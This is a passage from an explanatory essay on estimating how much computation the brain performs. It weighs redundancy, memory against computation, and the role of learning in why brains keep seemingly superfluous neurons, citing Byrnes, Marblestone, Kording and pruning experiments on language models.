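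Byrnes attributes the low figure partly to the brain having to learn the same thing many times. Each small patch of the primary visual cortex handles its own part of the scene and has to learn separately to detect edges. Many artificial vision networks store one edge detector and apply it across the whole image.

That redundancy is real, but removing it saves memory, not computation. Suppose 100,000 patches of an image each need the same detector, which has 1,000 weights. The brain has to store 100 million weights, while the artificial network stores 1,000 and reuses them. Both have to perform 100 million multiplications to examine the whole image, so it would be a mistake to divide a FLOP/s estimate by the 100,000-fold memory saving.

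Saving memory can even increase computation. One of Byrnes's commenters argued that the fastest circuits are never the most compact. A large table of ready-made answers takes up space but needs only one look-up, whereas with a compressed version, the system may have to use all its stored numbers to recover one answer. In that case, an artificial system with much less memory than a brain could need more operations per second.

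Learning may be the best reason to keep neurons that look superfluous. Byrnes accepted in his 2024 corrections that he had confused how much information a brain stores with how much it can store. He now suggests that the spare capacity may hold an enormous number of tentative hypotheses about the world, almost all of them false, in case evidence for one of them builds up. Someone who measured only what the brain knew at a given moment would count most of this capacity as redundant.

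Marblestone similarly told Open Philanthropy that all of the brain's neurons and synapses might be there to make it more likely to find a solution while learning, after which a much smaller computation could do the same job. He also suggested that the brain might need so many neurons because of online learning, in which a system keeps learning while it is in use. So the size of the discount could depend on whether the artificial system has finished learning.

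The earlier experiments on language models may not count against this. Small networks learned about as well as networks pruned from a larger one, but the small networks trained on up to 250 billion tokens, far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The commenter who raised the problem of sparse connections argued that a brain can add synapses fairly easily but can't easily get more experience, which would favour a large network that learns from little data.

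Kording thinks that learning takes the brain about as much computation as processing does, though he adds that artificial systems might need to update themselves less often. If he is right, a system that no longer learns could use about half as much computation, even if it kept all its neurons. A system that had to keep learning as quickly as a person does, from as little experience, might need many of the neurons that seem redundant in a test of what it already knows.
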